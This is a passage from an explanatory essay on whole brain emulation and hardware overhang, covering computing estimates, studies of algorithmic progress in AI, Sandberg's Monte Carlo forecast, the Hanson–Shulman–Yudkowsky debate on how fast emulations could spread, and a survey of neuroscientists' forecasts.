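Fitting works less well when the recording doesn't contain the answer. In the previous section's example, any two connection strengths that added up to 1 fitted perfectly, so a fitting program would stop at whichever pair it reached first. A faster computer would finish sooner but be no more likely to find the right pair. Chaotic networks cause a different problem, because a tiny change to one number can alter everything the network does later. Over long stretches, the calculated slopes become enormous and stop being a useful guide, so modellers have to fit short pieces of activity.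 Zanichelli and colleagues welcome the new software but describe present models as "severely data-constrained".

Networks that only predict neural activity can still reduce the number of experiments needed. With a network like the 2025 model of mouse visual cortex, researchers can try any number of artificial films to find those that should excite a particular neuron. Princeton University (2025) describes using models of this kind, called digital twins, to develop hypotheses that laboratories can test. A laboratory with a good digital twin might run ten well-chosen experiments instead of hundreds. It would still have to run those ten, and the twin would be least reliable for experiments unlike those in its training data.

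In principle, researchers could avoid some measurements by calculating how a synapse behaves from the physics of its molecules. Enough computing power would eventually make this practical. Simulations that follow individual atoms currently cover microseconds, while learning at a synapse takes minutes or hours. Researchers would also first need to know which molecules each synapse contains, and in what amounts.

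### Re-running evolution

Evolution produced brains without any knowledge of how they work, so a powerful enough computer might do the same by brute-force search. A program would create many random variations of a simple nervous system, keep those whose simulated animals did best, vary them again, and repeat the process until something intelligent appeared.

A rough calculation shows how much computing evolution may have used. By a common estimate, about 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has a brain like a fruit fly's, and simulating one takes 10^9 FLOP/s, as the count of synaptic events quoted earlier suggests, simulating them all takes 10^28 FLOP/s. Over the roughly 400 million years that insects have existed, this comes to about 10^44 operations. Colossus, at its 2024 peak of 10^20 FLOP/s, would need about 4 × 10^16 years, or three million times the age of the universe. The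 total leaves out every other animal and the simulated world the animals would need to live in.

Programmers could surely do better than nature, because evolution had no goal of producing intelligence and most of the selection among those insects was for other traits, such as wings and resistance to disease. But to finish in a year on Colossus, a search would have to be about 4 × 10^16 times more efficient than evolution. One run also might not be enough, because intelligence may almost never evolve. Its evolution on Earth doesn't rule this out, since any beings able to ask the question would find that it had evolved on their planet.

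Even if the search found a program that thinks, that program would not be an emulation, because nothing in the search would steer it toward the wiring and memories of a particular mouse. Researchers could use a much smaller search to find one missing part, such as a learning rule that makes a simulated circuit change as a real one does. They would have enough computing power for that, but many rules might fit the same data, and researchers would need further experiments to choose between them.

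### How far computing can replace measurement

Speeding up one part of a project helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. The Wellcome estimate for a mouse map was 17 years, including about five for imaging with twenty microscopes. If unlimited computing power made everything except imaging instantaneous, the project would still take about five years, a speedup of about 3.4 times. Using forty microscopes would halve the imaging time but require buying twenty more. More equipment would not shorten an experiment on long-term memory or the weeks a mouse takes to grow up.

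Defenders of the objection could correctly reply that better programs sometimes also reduce how much measuring is necessary. If a better tracing program could work from images made of 20-nanometre cubes instead of 10-nanometre ones, each microscope would have an eighth as many cubes to image. This might shorten the microscope work more than any improvement in the microscopes has.

Such savings are possible when the data contain more than the old programs could extract. An electron microscope image holds enough information to follow most fibres, which is why people can correct the tracing, but it doesn't show which receptors sit at each synapse. A program can guess the receptors from the shape of the cell only if somebody has already measured both in other cells. Computing power can therefore help researchers infer a lot from existing measurements, but it can't replace a kind of measurement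 that nobody has taken.

### How AI used the hardware

The history of AI is the best support for the objection. AI developers avoided much of the software problem that Shulman and Sandberg described in 2010 by writing fairly simple programs that learned the rest from data, using large amounts of computing power.

The AI researcher Rich Sutton gave the best-known account of this in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He argued that general methods that use growing computing power well, chiefly search and learning, had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem. The lesson was bitter for researchers who had spent years putting their knowledge of chess or speech into programs. Sutton's view is close to Moravec's, but he didn't claim that hardware is enough. Somebody still has to find a method that improves with more computing power, and most methods stop improving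 at some point.

*The hardware is the software* (Lavdevant, Wright and colleagues, 2023) argues that the available hardware also affects which methods win. The chess computer Deep Blue played in a way that suited its special chips and wasn't much like human thought. Neural networks advanced rapidly after 2012, when researchers trained one called AlexNet on GPUs, which are very good at multiplying the large tables of numbers that such networks use. Lavdevant and colleagues think hardware has influenced modern AI more than neuroscience has. In their view, neuroscience contributed some broad ideas, most importantly that large networks of simple connected units can become intelligent, but the details of real cells hardly mattered.

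This partly vindicates the people in the 2010 argument who expected software to follow hardware. Their critics were right that nobody knew the right algorithms, but developers turned out not to need a full theory of intelligence. They did need suitable data, and for language models they could cheaply collect text that people had already written for other reasons. No comparable store of brain measurements has built up as a by-product of other activity.

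Progress in AI has also been less abrupt than a large overhang would suggest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of ability. The best models improved by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, probably because developers had learned to train models that reason at length before answering. The rate nearly doubled, but progress remained gradual. The date and size of the change are uncertain. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on invented data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

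### Whether better methods depend on larger machines

An overhang can build up only if a new method would have worked well on machines that already existed. If a method works well only on the largest machines, and developers can recognise its value only by trying it there, they will discover it at about the time those machines become available, and little excess computing power will build up beforehand.

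Ho and colleagues measured how quickly methods improve by relating a model's ability C to the computing F used to train it:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much ability rises as computing increases, and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, then calculated how b changed over time. On average, b rose by 0.297 a year and k was 0.168, so the computing needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Estimates of this factor ranged from 1 (no improvement) to 50, mostly because the three generations gave different values of k.

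The formula assumes that a better method raises b but doesn't change k, so the method saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. If a better method also raises k, that proportion grows as the machines get larger. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to check whether better methods raise k.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. Most changes reduced the computing needed by less than half, and the saving hardly varied with scale. The exception was the transformer, a design from 2017 that compares all the words in a passage with one another. Before it, developers often used LSTMs, networks that read one word at a time and carry a summary forward. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and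 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

Extending these trends to the scale of a large training run in 2023, they calculated that methods introduced since 2012 had reduced the computing required by a factor of about 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounts for another 3.7. Both changes matter more in large runs, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a very small model trained with 10^16 operations, all the progress since 2012 might reduce the computing required by a factor of only about 20.

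The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and leading models have many billions. Researchers have also spent far more effort on tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, which may explain part of the difference between them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) provides some independent support for the general pattern, reporting that several of the most influential changes had no effect on a small model's performance or made it slightly worse.

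Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, provides evidence on the other side. He looked up the experiments behind 36 methods used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers limited to eight H100 GPUs, or to the amount of computing used to train the 2019 language model GPT-2, could have developed about half of these methods. His figures leave out later work to confirm that a method holds up at scale, as well as failed experiments, which may have used much more computing than the published ones.

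The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations to develop on one machine with eight GPUs, or five to six days at full speed. If prices fell at the rate Grace reported, the same money would have bought a tenth of the speed four years earlier, and the experiments would have taken about two months. So the hardware needed to find the transformer probably existed several years before anyone thought of it.

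These findings are compatible. People can invent a method on a small machine, but its full value may appear only after years of building larger ones. There was a small overhang before 2017, because existing computers could have done more with a transformer than with an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at about 77-fold for the training runs of that time. Most of the transformer's later benefit came from machines built afterward.

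Large AI companies now have little idle computing capacity because they keep finding uses for more. But an overhang can also consist of busy machines that their owners could switch to a better use.

### Brain-like algorithms

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues that such an overhang exists. He thinks present hardware is already much more powerful than human-level intelligence needs, and that what is missing is a better algorithm, such as the one the brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and people learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model reads in training.

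Growing up may take far less computing than training a leading AI model. If Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, twenty years of life take about 6 × 10^23 operations. Barnett's figures imply that developers used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train leading models in 2025, or roughly 16 to 160 times as many. A program that learned as efficiently as a person could then have gone through many twenty-year educations with the computing used for one training run. This comparison treats the model and the person as equally able, which is hard to judge because each can do things that the other can't.

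A computer chip has about as many transistors as a brain has neurons, but a transistor can switch around a billion times a second, while an average neuron fires about once. Counting parts is therefore a poor way to measure how much work they can do. The difference in speed also weakens some critics' objection that the chip falls short because each transistor connects to only a few others, while a neuron has thousands of synapses.

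A better objection is that a baby doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has already done part of the learning. The size of the genome limits how much this can explain. Human DNA has about three billion letters, which a computer could store in 750 megabytes. By the earlier estimate, the strengths of a brain's synapses take up about 60 terabytes, which is 80,000 times as much. Genes can't specify most of those strengths individually, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience. But 750 megabytes is plenty for a very good learning algorithm and some helpful instincts, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find them. The objection therefore suggests that the algorithm could be hard to find, but it does little to show that the algorithm would need a large computer.

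Lavdevant and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the brain's methods would transfer well to chips. Brains and chips have very different physical strengths, so methods that suit one may suit the other badly. The brain simulations described earlier used only about 1% of their machines' peak arithmetic speed, while AI training comes much closer to the peak. If scattered memory access slowed a brain-like algorithm as much as it slowed those simulations, the algorithm could lose most of its advantage on present hardware.

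Carlsmith's estimate is also only a central guess. If matching a brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, which is still within the range he considers, the twenty years come to 6 × 10^25 operations, about as many as a leading training run, and the apparent surplus disappears. Ordinary progress could also eliminate it, without any single discovery. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate, AI developers would make up even a 160-fold difference in under three years. At the bottom of their range, developers would never make it up.

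Byrnes's position remains plausible. One argument for it comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who point out that some methods may make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers who try ideas on small machines first would discard such a method, and it could go undiscovered for years while the hardware to run it was already being used for other work. Nobody can rule this out or say how large the resulting overhang would be, since its size depends on an algorithm nobody has seen.

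### An overhang for AI and an overhang for emulation

Better methods keep reducing the computing power that AI needs, so the size of an overhang for AI depends on what methods people might still discover. New methods can reduce the computing needs of an emulation much less, because it has to copy the brain's own steps. Programmers can make the simulation more efficient, and might replace a computationally demanding model of a neuron with a trained network that needs less computing power, but only after they know what the neuron does.

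The two kinds of missing knowledge can also arrive at different times. If neuroscientists worked out the rule by which the cortex learns, AI developers could immediately try it on a network with random starting connections. If it worked well, they could use the hardware overhang for AI without mapping any brains. An emulation project would need the same rule plus the wiring and synaptic strengths of a particular brain. The success of learning systems since 2010 is therefore good evidence that computing power can be useful even when theory is lacking, but only weak evidence about emulation, where much of the missing knowledge is a record of one animal's brain.

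## What follows if the knowledge arrives when hardware is plentiful?

Scanning a brain, modelling it and running the model take different technologies. Sandberg and Bostrom thought these were unlikely to mature at the same time if they developed fairly independently. The last technology to mature will largely determine how expensive the first emulation is, how many copies can follow it and how much warning people get. Bostrom repeated the point about warning in his book *Superintelligence*, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion guide.

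### Which technology comes last

If computing power comes last, researchers will have a scan and a working model but no machine large enough to run a human brain. They could run smaller brains in the meantime, so anyone following the news would see human emulation coming. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that a mouse emulation would become affordable 11 to 19 years before a human one, a cat 6 to 10 years before and a macaque 3 to 5 years before, depending on how fast computing prices fall. They assumed that the computing needed rises in proportion to the number of synapses.

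The first human emulation would also be very expensive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of blog posts written mostly in 2008, includes an example by the economist James Miller. A group spends $300 million to run one emulation as soon as that sum is enough. By renting other people's computers when demand is low, it gets a thousand hours on about $3 billion worth of hardware. The emulation might take ten seconds to do one second of human thinking, so it couldn't replace any workers, but everybody would expect cheaper emulations within their lifetimes.

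If scanning comes last because microscopes are good enough but too slow, a sponsor can buy more of them. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the pace to depend on investment in that case, which would give governments and large investors more control over when emulation arrives. If scanning comes last because no instrument can capture the necessary detail, money is less useful, and a new kind of instrument could bring a sudden breakthrough.

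They expected emulation to arrive just as suddenly if modelling comes last. Once the model worked, researchers could move quickly from simple animals to complex ones using fairly small computers, and society might have little time to think about human emulation before it arrived. People who worry about a hardware overhang worry most about this case.

This scenario is rather unlikely in its pure form, though, because somebody would have to scan a whole human brain before anyone knew how to use the scan. Schons put the cost of the first human wiring map at about $100 billion. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves noted that slow progress in one part of the field reduces demand and funding for the others, which would affect scanning much more than computing. It seems more likely that modellers would succeed with a mouse first, and that sponsors would then pay for thousands of microscopes. Hardware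 would still be plentiful when the human emulation arrived, but the public would have had years of notice.

### Counting the copies

Let C be the computing power available and R the amount that one emulation needs to run in real time. If N copies run at s times the speed of a biological brain, then at most

N × s = C / R

At the doubled size that xAI planned, Colossus would reach a peak of about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If an emulation needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a cluster of that size has enough arithmetic to run 200,000 copies in real time. If it needs 10^18, there is enough for 200. If it needs 10^22, the cluster would take at least 50 seconds to compute each second of thought for a single copy.

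Memory limits reduce these numbers a great deal. If the added chips have as much fast memory as the original ones, the doubled cluster has 16 petabytes. The table uses the earlier estimate of 1.6 petabytes for a point-neuron brain and Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for the two more demanding models.

| Model | Computing needed | Real-time copies, by arithmetic | Memory per copy | Copies, by memory |
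|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons, event-driven | 10^15 FLOP/s | 200,000 | 1.6 petabytes | 10 |
| Spiking neurons (level 4) | 10^18 FLOP/s | 200 | 8 petabytes | 2 |
| Ion channels and currents (level 5) | 10^22 FLOP/s | none | 10 petabytes | 1, at a fiftieth of normal speed or less |

Programmers could partly overcome this limit. In the 1.6-petabyte estimate, 15 of the 16 bytes for each synapse record where it is and which neurons it connects. Copies of the same brain start with the same wiring, so they could share those 15 bytes and store only the remaining byte separately. The cluster could then hold about 145 copies, as long as learning changed only the strengths of their synapses and not the wiring.

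The owner of the cluster could instead run fewer copies faster. A cluster with enough arithmetic for 200 real-time emulations could in principle run one at 200 times normal speed, and a year of thought would take less than two days. But the parts of one brain have to exchange spikes constantly, which separate copies don't have to do. If a spike takes a millisecond to travel along a nerve fibre, a program running at 200 times normal speed has five microseconds to deliver it, possibly to the far side of the building. The fastest human-sized simulation with a reported speed was 65 times slower than a brain, so it is much safer to expect an overhang to produce many copies than very fast ones.

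These figures also assume the hardware runs at peak speed. CerebroSim used only about 1% of its machine's arithmetic capacity, and at that rate the 200 copies in the level 4 row would fall to two.

### Early and soft, late and sharp

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg summarizes the conclusion he and Shulman drew about timing from the software bottleneck in AI. He first argues that anyone who thinks the software is easy should expect human-level AI as soon as the hardware allows it, on a machine close to the largest its makers can afford. The makers would have little computing power left to run more copies, so AI's effect would at first grow only about as fast as hardware improves.

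If the software is hard to develop, we should expect human-level AI to arrive later, with a hardware overhang that its makers could use to run many copies, or larger or faster versions. Salamon (2011) makes the same point about speed. Sandberg concluded that an early breakthrough would lead to a soft singularity and a late one to a sharp singularity, and that "it is hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity".

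He thought the sharp case was dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, and whoever was ahead would be tempted to neglect safety. So he hoped emulation would come early. He also considered slowing the improvement of computer chips, but doubted that anyone would want to.

The argument is sound if everyone knows roughly how much computing power the program will need, but for emulation nobody does. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated many futures under different assumptions about computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience. Emulation was more likely to be of a less detailed kind when it came early, and computing was more likely to be a difficulty when it came late. This is nearly the reverse of what the 2010 argument suggests, but it makes sense. One reason emulation might arrive late is that it needs 10^25 FLOP/s, in which case the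 first emulations would be expensive and rare, and the transition would be gradual.

Emulation could also arrive both early and abruptly. If point neurons turned out to be enough, and somebody obtained the data for a human brain next year, the large clusters to run it would already exist. The ratio C/R at the time of the first success is therefore a better guide than the date to how abrupt the arrival would be. Delay increases this ratio only if the hard part is something other than computing.

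### Hanson, Shulman and Yudkowsky

The most detailed argument about how quickly emulations would change the world comes from the economist Robin Hanson, in posts collected in his book with Yudkowsky. He expected large changes but no sudden takeover by one group. He thought investors would ignore emulation while an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost a trillion dollars, partly because "there are just too many smart-looking idiots making crazy claims around". Once such an attempt cost less than a billion, he expected dozens of groups to try. Most would fail within ten years, and their rivals would learn from their mistakes.

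Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected the leader to be at most about a year ahead. The first emulation would cost more to run than a person's wages. Its makers would spend some time making it cheaper, then might need months or years to get it past regulators and persuade employers to use it. Information would leak throughout this period. The winners might make trillions of dollars, and a leading country might become as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson didn't think anyone would get far enough ahead to control the world.

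Carl Shulman replied that the project could use its emulations to improve the emulation software. He described this with three quantities. The stock of knowledge s is the number of researcher-years already spent on the design, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Since e depends on how much the researchers have learned, knowledge grows at the rate

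ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman argued that progress would be very slow with too little hardware, and that ten times the hardware needed for steady growth would cause an immediate explosion. A government could provide the hardware by taking over the country's server farms, which he thought could run many millions of copies.

In this equation, multiplying h by ten makes everything happen ten times sooner but changes nothing else. If e doubles whenever s doubles, knowledge grows exponentially, and a doubling that takes ten months with the original hardware takes one month with ten times as much. If each improvement is instead harder than the last, so that e grows only as the square root of s, each doubling takes longer than the one before, however much hardware researchers have. An overhang could therefore fit ten years of progress into one, which most people would call an explosion. But whether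 growth keeps accelerating depends on how hard the remaining improvements are, and nobody has measured that.

The equation also leaves out the serial bottleneck that Sandberg and Shulman described two years later, because it treats ten people working for one year as equal to one person working for ten. Emulations could partly overcome this bottleneck. Those that run faster than people would finish sequential work sooner, and many of their experiments would be on emulation software, so they wouldn't have to wait for a laboratory. But they would have to share the hardware with those experiments.

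The number of copies matters too. Shulman supposed that a billion-dollar project would already employ thousands of people. Another 145 emulated engineers on the cluster above would help such a project but not transform it. By the same memory estimate, a million copies would need nearly 7,000 such clusters. Shulman's explosion requires either far more hardware than one of today's largest clusters or a much more compact emulation.

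Hanson's main objection was that when the project uses an emulation for its own research, it gives up the rent a customer would have paid, so making emulations gives it no special advantage in research. He also argued that any rival with enough money could invest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, answered that the project gets its emulations at cost while everyone else pays the market price, and that this advantage grows. Shulman added that only the project could turn money into research so cheaply until the design leaked.

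Hanson is right that a company gives up rent by keeping a valuable tool to itself, but it may still earn more that way, especially if renting the tool out would reveal how it works. The disagreement is mostly about whether one group could stay ahead. If the design leaked within a month and hardware was plentiful everywhere, no single group would necessarily win, but the world could still change very quickly.

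Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about whether copies would cooperate. Shulman thought that thousands of copies of one loyal person would share aims, and that their owners could keep them loyal by regularly replacing them with a saved version. Hanson pointed out that twins fight and political movements split. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) extends the idea to groups of copies whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group. Such groups could get more work from each computer, for instance by saving an emulation when it is well rested and making a fresh copy for every short task. It is hard to predict whether people would accept this. Shulman cites a survey in which about a third of philosophers thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

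Yudkowsky did not simply side with Shulman. He regarded emulations as ordinary people running on different material, and he didn't think Hanson's scenario amounted to an intelligence explosion. He expected something more dramatic if researchers learned to alter emulated minds, and he doubted that humans would stay in charge of a larger population of faster emulations for long. He was more sceptical than Hanson that researchers could make emulations much cheaper without understanding how they worked.

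### Wasteful first versions

The overhang calculation assumes R is fixed, but the first emulation will probably need much more computing power than later ones. Its makers won't know which details they can safely leave out, so they will keep as many as they can. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this might happen. The first emulation might then use all the hardware its makers could get, leaving none for copies.

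The usual reply is that developers could quickly make the first emulation more efficient. If it needed 10^22 FLOP/s and later versions needed 10^18, the cluster above would go from running one emulation at a fiftieth of normal speed to having enough arithmetic for 200 in real time, with no new hardware. Hanson expected several factors of ten to come easily and further gains to become difficult soon afterwards. Special-purpose chips could also help, although a company would need time to design and make them. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a study of climate modelling in which custom processors reduced costs 24- to 34-fold.

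Yudkowsky thought saving several factors of ten was a very strong claim, arguing that programmers would have to understand the emulation almost well enough to write an AI from scratch. Hanson answered that he meant savings from trimming an unnecessarily detailed first version. Hanson's argument is stronger, because replacing the chemistry of a neuron with a simpler rule requires knowing what the neuron does, but not how the whole brain thinks. A working emulation would also make it much easier to learn what the neuron does. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest using a very detailed model as a benchmark, so that researchers can remove one process at a time and see whether anything important changes.

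Some of the checking would still be slow. A simplification that gradually damages memory or mood might show no effect for months of simulated time, and at a fiftieth of normal speed, one simulated month takes more than four years. Researchers could test small pieces of brain much faster, but some faults would appear only in a whole brain. Yudkowsky objected that testing shortcuts on a human mind could amount to torture or killing, but Hanson thought such tests acceptable with a willing volunteer.

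If the first emulation wastes computing power, the sharp change comes after the first success. The delay could be a few months or many years, depending on how much of the checking requires running a whole-brain emulation for a long time.

### Machines that are already busy

Emulations could use the large clusters only if somebody paid more than the current users do, or if a government took over the machines.

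In Shulman's account, which follows earlier work by Hanson, people will keep running more copies of an emulation as long as each copy can earn more than its hardware costs to rent. Rents rise as copies compete for machines, and wages fall as they compete for work, until the two are equal. Suppose an emulation needs one GPU that rents for $2 an hour and does work worth $50 an hour. Its owner could pay up to 25 times the going rent and still break even, and few other users could match that.

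The result is very different if an emulation needs more hardware. At 80 gigabytes per GPU, a single point-neuron brain of 1.6 petabytes needs 20,000 GPUs, which would cost $40,000 an hour at the same rent. Even if 145 copies shared their wiring on 200,000 GPUs, each would cost about $2,800 an hour. A laboratory might run such an emulation for research or prestige, but hardly any job pays that much, so companies would have no reason to clear their clusters for it.

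A machine can therefore be powerful enough to run many emulations even though each one costs more to run than it could earn. The rapid spread that Hanson and Shulman discuss begins only when an emulation costs less than the wages of the person it replaces. Other AI systems could delay this further by doing the same work on the same chips for less money. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that human-level AI would remove some of the economic reasons for emulating brains.

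### How much warning

Even if emulation arrived abruptly, there would normally be some warning signs. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap passes through a simple animal such as the worm, then an insect or snail that can learn, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a person. They suggest training an animal, scanning it, and then checking whether the emulation remembers the training. If an emulated mouse remembered its way through a maze, scientists everywhere would notice.

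A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* explains why such signs might still come late. Most technology improves gradually because people design it piece by piece, whereas emulators would in effect be stealing a finished design. The commenter compares this to living near an advanced civilisation that keeps its nanotechnology locked up. People could spend years improving their lock-picking tools without gaining any nanotechnology, then get all of it when the lock opened. Another commenter gives an example from code-breaking. The designer of a cipher called Nimbus believed that breaking it would require trying all 2^128 keys, but less than a year after publication somebody found a method that took about 2^10 steps. The commenter adds that this rarely happens to ciphers that have long been in use.

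The lock is a good comparison for a single missing rule, such as how synapses change with learning. It fits the rest of emulation less well, because scanning a human brain would require a very visible industrial project. A mouse emulation would probably come first, and if so, the warning would last at least as long as it takes to scan a human brain. That minimum would be short only if somebody had already scanned a person or scanning had become much cheaper by then.

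People would also have to believe the signs. After the "uploaded" fly of 2026, many will probably dismiss the next announcement, and outside scientists might need months to confirm a real success. A government or company that recognised one early would have some reason to keep quiet. Miller expected military rivals to take large safety risks if they thought they were in a race, while Hanson replied that there need not be a race.

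### One brain, many copies

The first person to have their brain emulated may not be an ideal worker. Current methods of mapping a brain destroy it, so the first scan might come from somebody who donated their brain after death, perhaps in old age. If the emulation was confused, even two hundred copies of it would be of little use to anyone but doctors. An emulation that combined data from many people, as Schons expects the earliest ones to do, might have no useful skills.

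The first successful emulation is more likely to use whatever brain the researchers have preserved best than one chosen for the person's traits. Once the method was reliable, the makers probably could choose whom to scan, as Hanson and Shulman both assumed they would. In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected companies to pick people who would stay sane and could earn high wages, and Shulman expected governments to pick clever and loyal experts.

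Copying would make up for some of this. If one emulation spends five years learning engineering, its owners can then make as many trained copies as the hardware allows. At ten times normal speed, the five years of training would take six months. But this works only if the model includes the right learning rule.

Sandberg and Bostrom mention some smaller delays. A new emulation might need practice to control an unfamiliar body, and people deprived of movement or sensation begin to think less clearly within a few days. A convincing virtual world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s. That is very little compared with the 10^18 FLOP/s they allowed for a brain at level 4. If a brain needed only 10^15, though, simulating its surroundings would noticeably reduce the number of copies the hardware could run.

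## How long might the gap last?

A hardware overhang begins when someone can afford a computer powerful enough to run a brain emulation, and it ends when someone has an emulation to run. Most published forecasts give a date only for the emulation. Estimating the length of the gap also requires a date for the hardware, which depends on how detailed the emulation must be.

Sandberg's 2014 model covers both dates. It is a Monte Carlo model, meaning a program picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how widely the results vary.

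### One run of Sandberg's model

Sandberg assumed that a human emulation requires enough computing power, a project able to pay for it, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Each run has six steps:

1. The program picks a level of detail. The choice centres on detailed models of a neuron's electrical behaviour, which the 2007 workshop favoured, and typically varies by about one level. The level determines how much computing power the emulation needs.
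2. It picks a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget of $1 million to $10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
3. It picks a future for computing prices by taking a random sample of historical data and fitting an S-shaped curve, so that progress eventually levels off. The hardware is ready when the budget buys enough computing power to run one emulation in real time.
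4. It picks a year within the next thirty when serious work on scanning begins. The time this work takes comes from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. If the number is negative, the program drops the minus sign.
5. The neuroscience starts in the same year, but its duration comes from a much wider bell curve, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. The emulation arrives when the hardware, the scanning and the neuroscience are all ready.

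Suppose a run draws level 4 and a budget that buys the necessary 10^18 FLOP/s in 2031. Scanning is ready in 2037 and the neuroscience in 2045, so the emulation arrives in 2045, after an overhang of 14 years. If only the level changes, to level 5, the emulation needs 10^22 FLOP/s. If computing prices fall tenfold every four years, the hardware is ready in 2047, and the emulation arrives that year with no overhang, two years later than at level 4.

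Sandberg ran his model 100,000 times. In 20% of runs, computing levelled off before it was good enough, so emulation never arrived. Among the rest, emulation arrived by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. Only 2.4% had it before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%, so there was an overhang of some length in about 43%.

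He measured the size of the overhang by the number of emulations that could run for $1 million when the first one arrived. If hardware came last, that number was at most one. Otherwise it was most often below 1,000, but it was at least several billion in the top 25% of cases and at least 10^16 in the top 10%.

Sandberg doubted that the largest numbers were plausible, and physics gives a good reason to discount them. In his median scenario for 2100, one dollar buys 7.7 × 10^26 instructions per second. If each instruction erased one bit, that hardware would use at least a megawatt. He notes that beyond 2050 his curves increasingly approach or pass the limit set by the energy needed to erase information, so either computers would have to work without erasing it or progress would slow down.

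### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Sandberg repeated the exercise with older computing data, collected by the economist William Nordhaus, and with an exponential curve, which never levels off.

| Assumption about computing | Median year for emulation | What comes last |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main data | 2064 | hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| S-shaped curve, Nordhaus's data | 2059 | hardware 32%, neuroscience 51%, scanning 17% |
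| Exponential curve | 2115 | usually hardware |

The exponential curve gives the latest date because it follows the long-term average and misses the faster growth after 2000. With Nordhaus's data, 51% of runs never produced an emulation, but those that did were more likely to have an overhang. The model therefore doesn't show whether hardware or knowledge will come last, because using a different record of past computer prices can reverse the result.

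The assumptions about knowledge are weaker still. Sandberg compared scanning to the human genome project and allowed about a decade. His bell curve gives the scanning of a human brain more than 17 years in only about a quarter of runs, although the Wellcome Trust expected a mouse brain to take that long. The model's budget also covers only computers, although the first human wiring map might cost $100 billion. Scanning should probably come last in more than 8% of runs.

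Sandberg says that nobody can find projects comparable to neuroscience until they know what kind of problem neuroscience is. He calls the model's inputs "the author's own guesses". The model is most useful for showing how guesses about the parts combine, and the date of 2064 deserves little weight.

### What has happened to the hardware since

Computing speed has kept up well. Level 4 needs 10^18 FLOP/s, which is a hundredth of Colossus's peak speed in 2024, or the peak speed of about 1,000 of its GPUs. They cost far less than $1 billion, the top of Sandberg's range, but a brain simulation would use only a small part of their peak speed and so would need more of them.

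Other forecasts of computing have also done well. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* describes a simulation on the K computer with 6.04 billion neurons, over a third of the number in the human cortex. The paper predicted that supercomputers of the 2020s, about 100 times as powerful, could simulate a whole brain. The Digital Brain has since reached 86 billion neurons. But the prediction was only about computing, and it came true without anyone having mapped a human brain.

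Sandberg's assumption about storage has held up poorly. He left storage out of his model because he thought it very likely that there would be enough of it many years before there was enough processing power. Disks are cheap, but a simulation needs its data in fast memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple mouse model takes around 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPU is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes, so holding the model in memory would take four to seven of them. If sufficient memory arrives later than sufficient processing power, the overhang starts later and is shorter than Sandberg's model implies.

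Another simplification has the opposite effect. Sandberg required the emulation to run in real time, and noted that a project that accepted a slower one could succeed earlier. An emulation running a hundred times slower needs a hundredth of the computing power. If computing prices fall tenfold every four years, the hardware date would come eight years earlier.

### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell their behaviour apart. For each of three species (worm, mouse and human), respondents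 gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that at least one emulation would have existed.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

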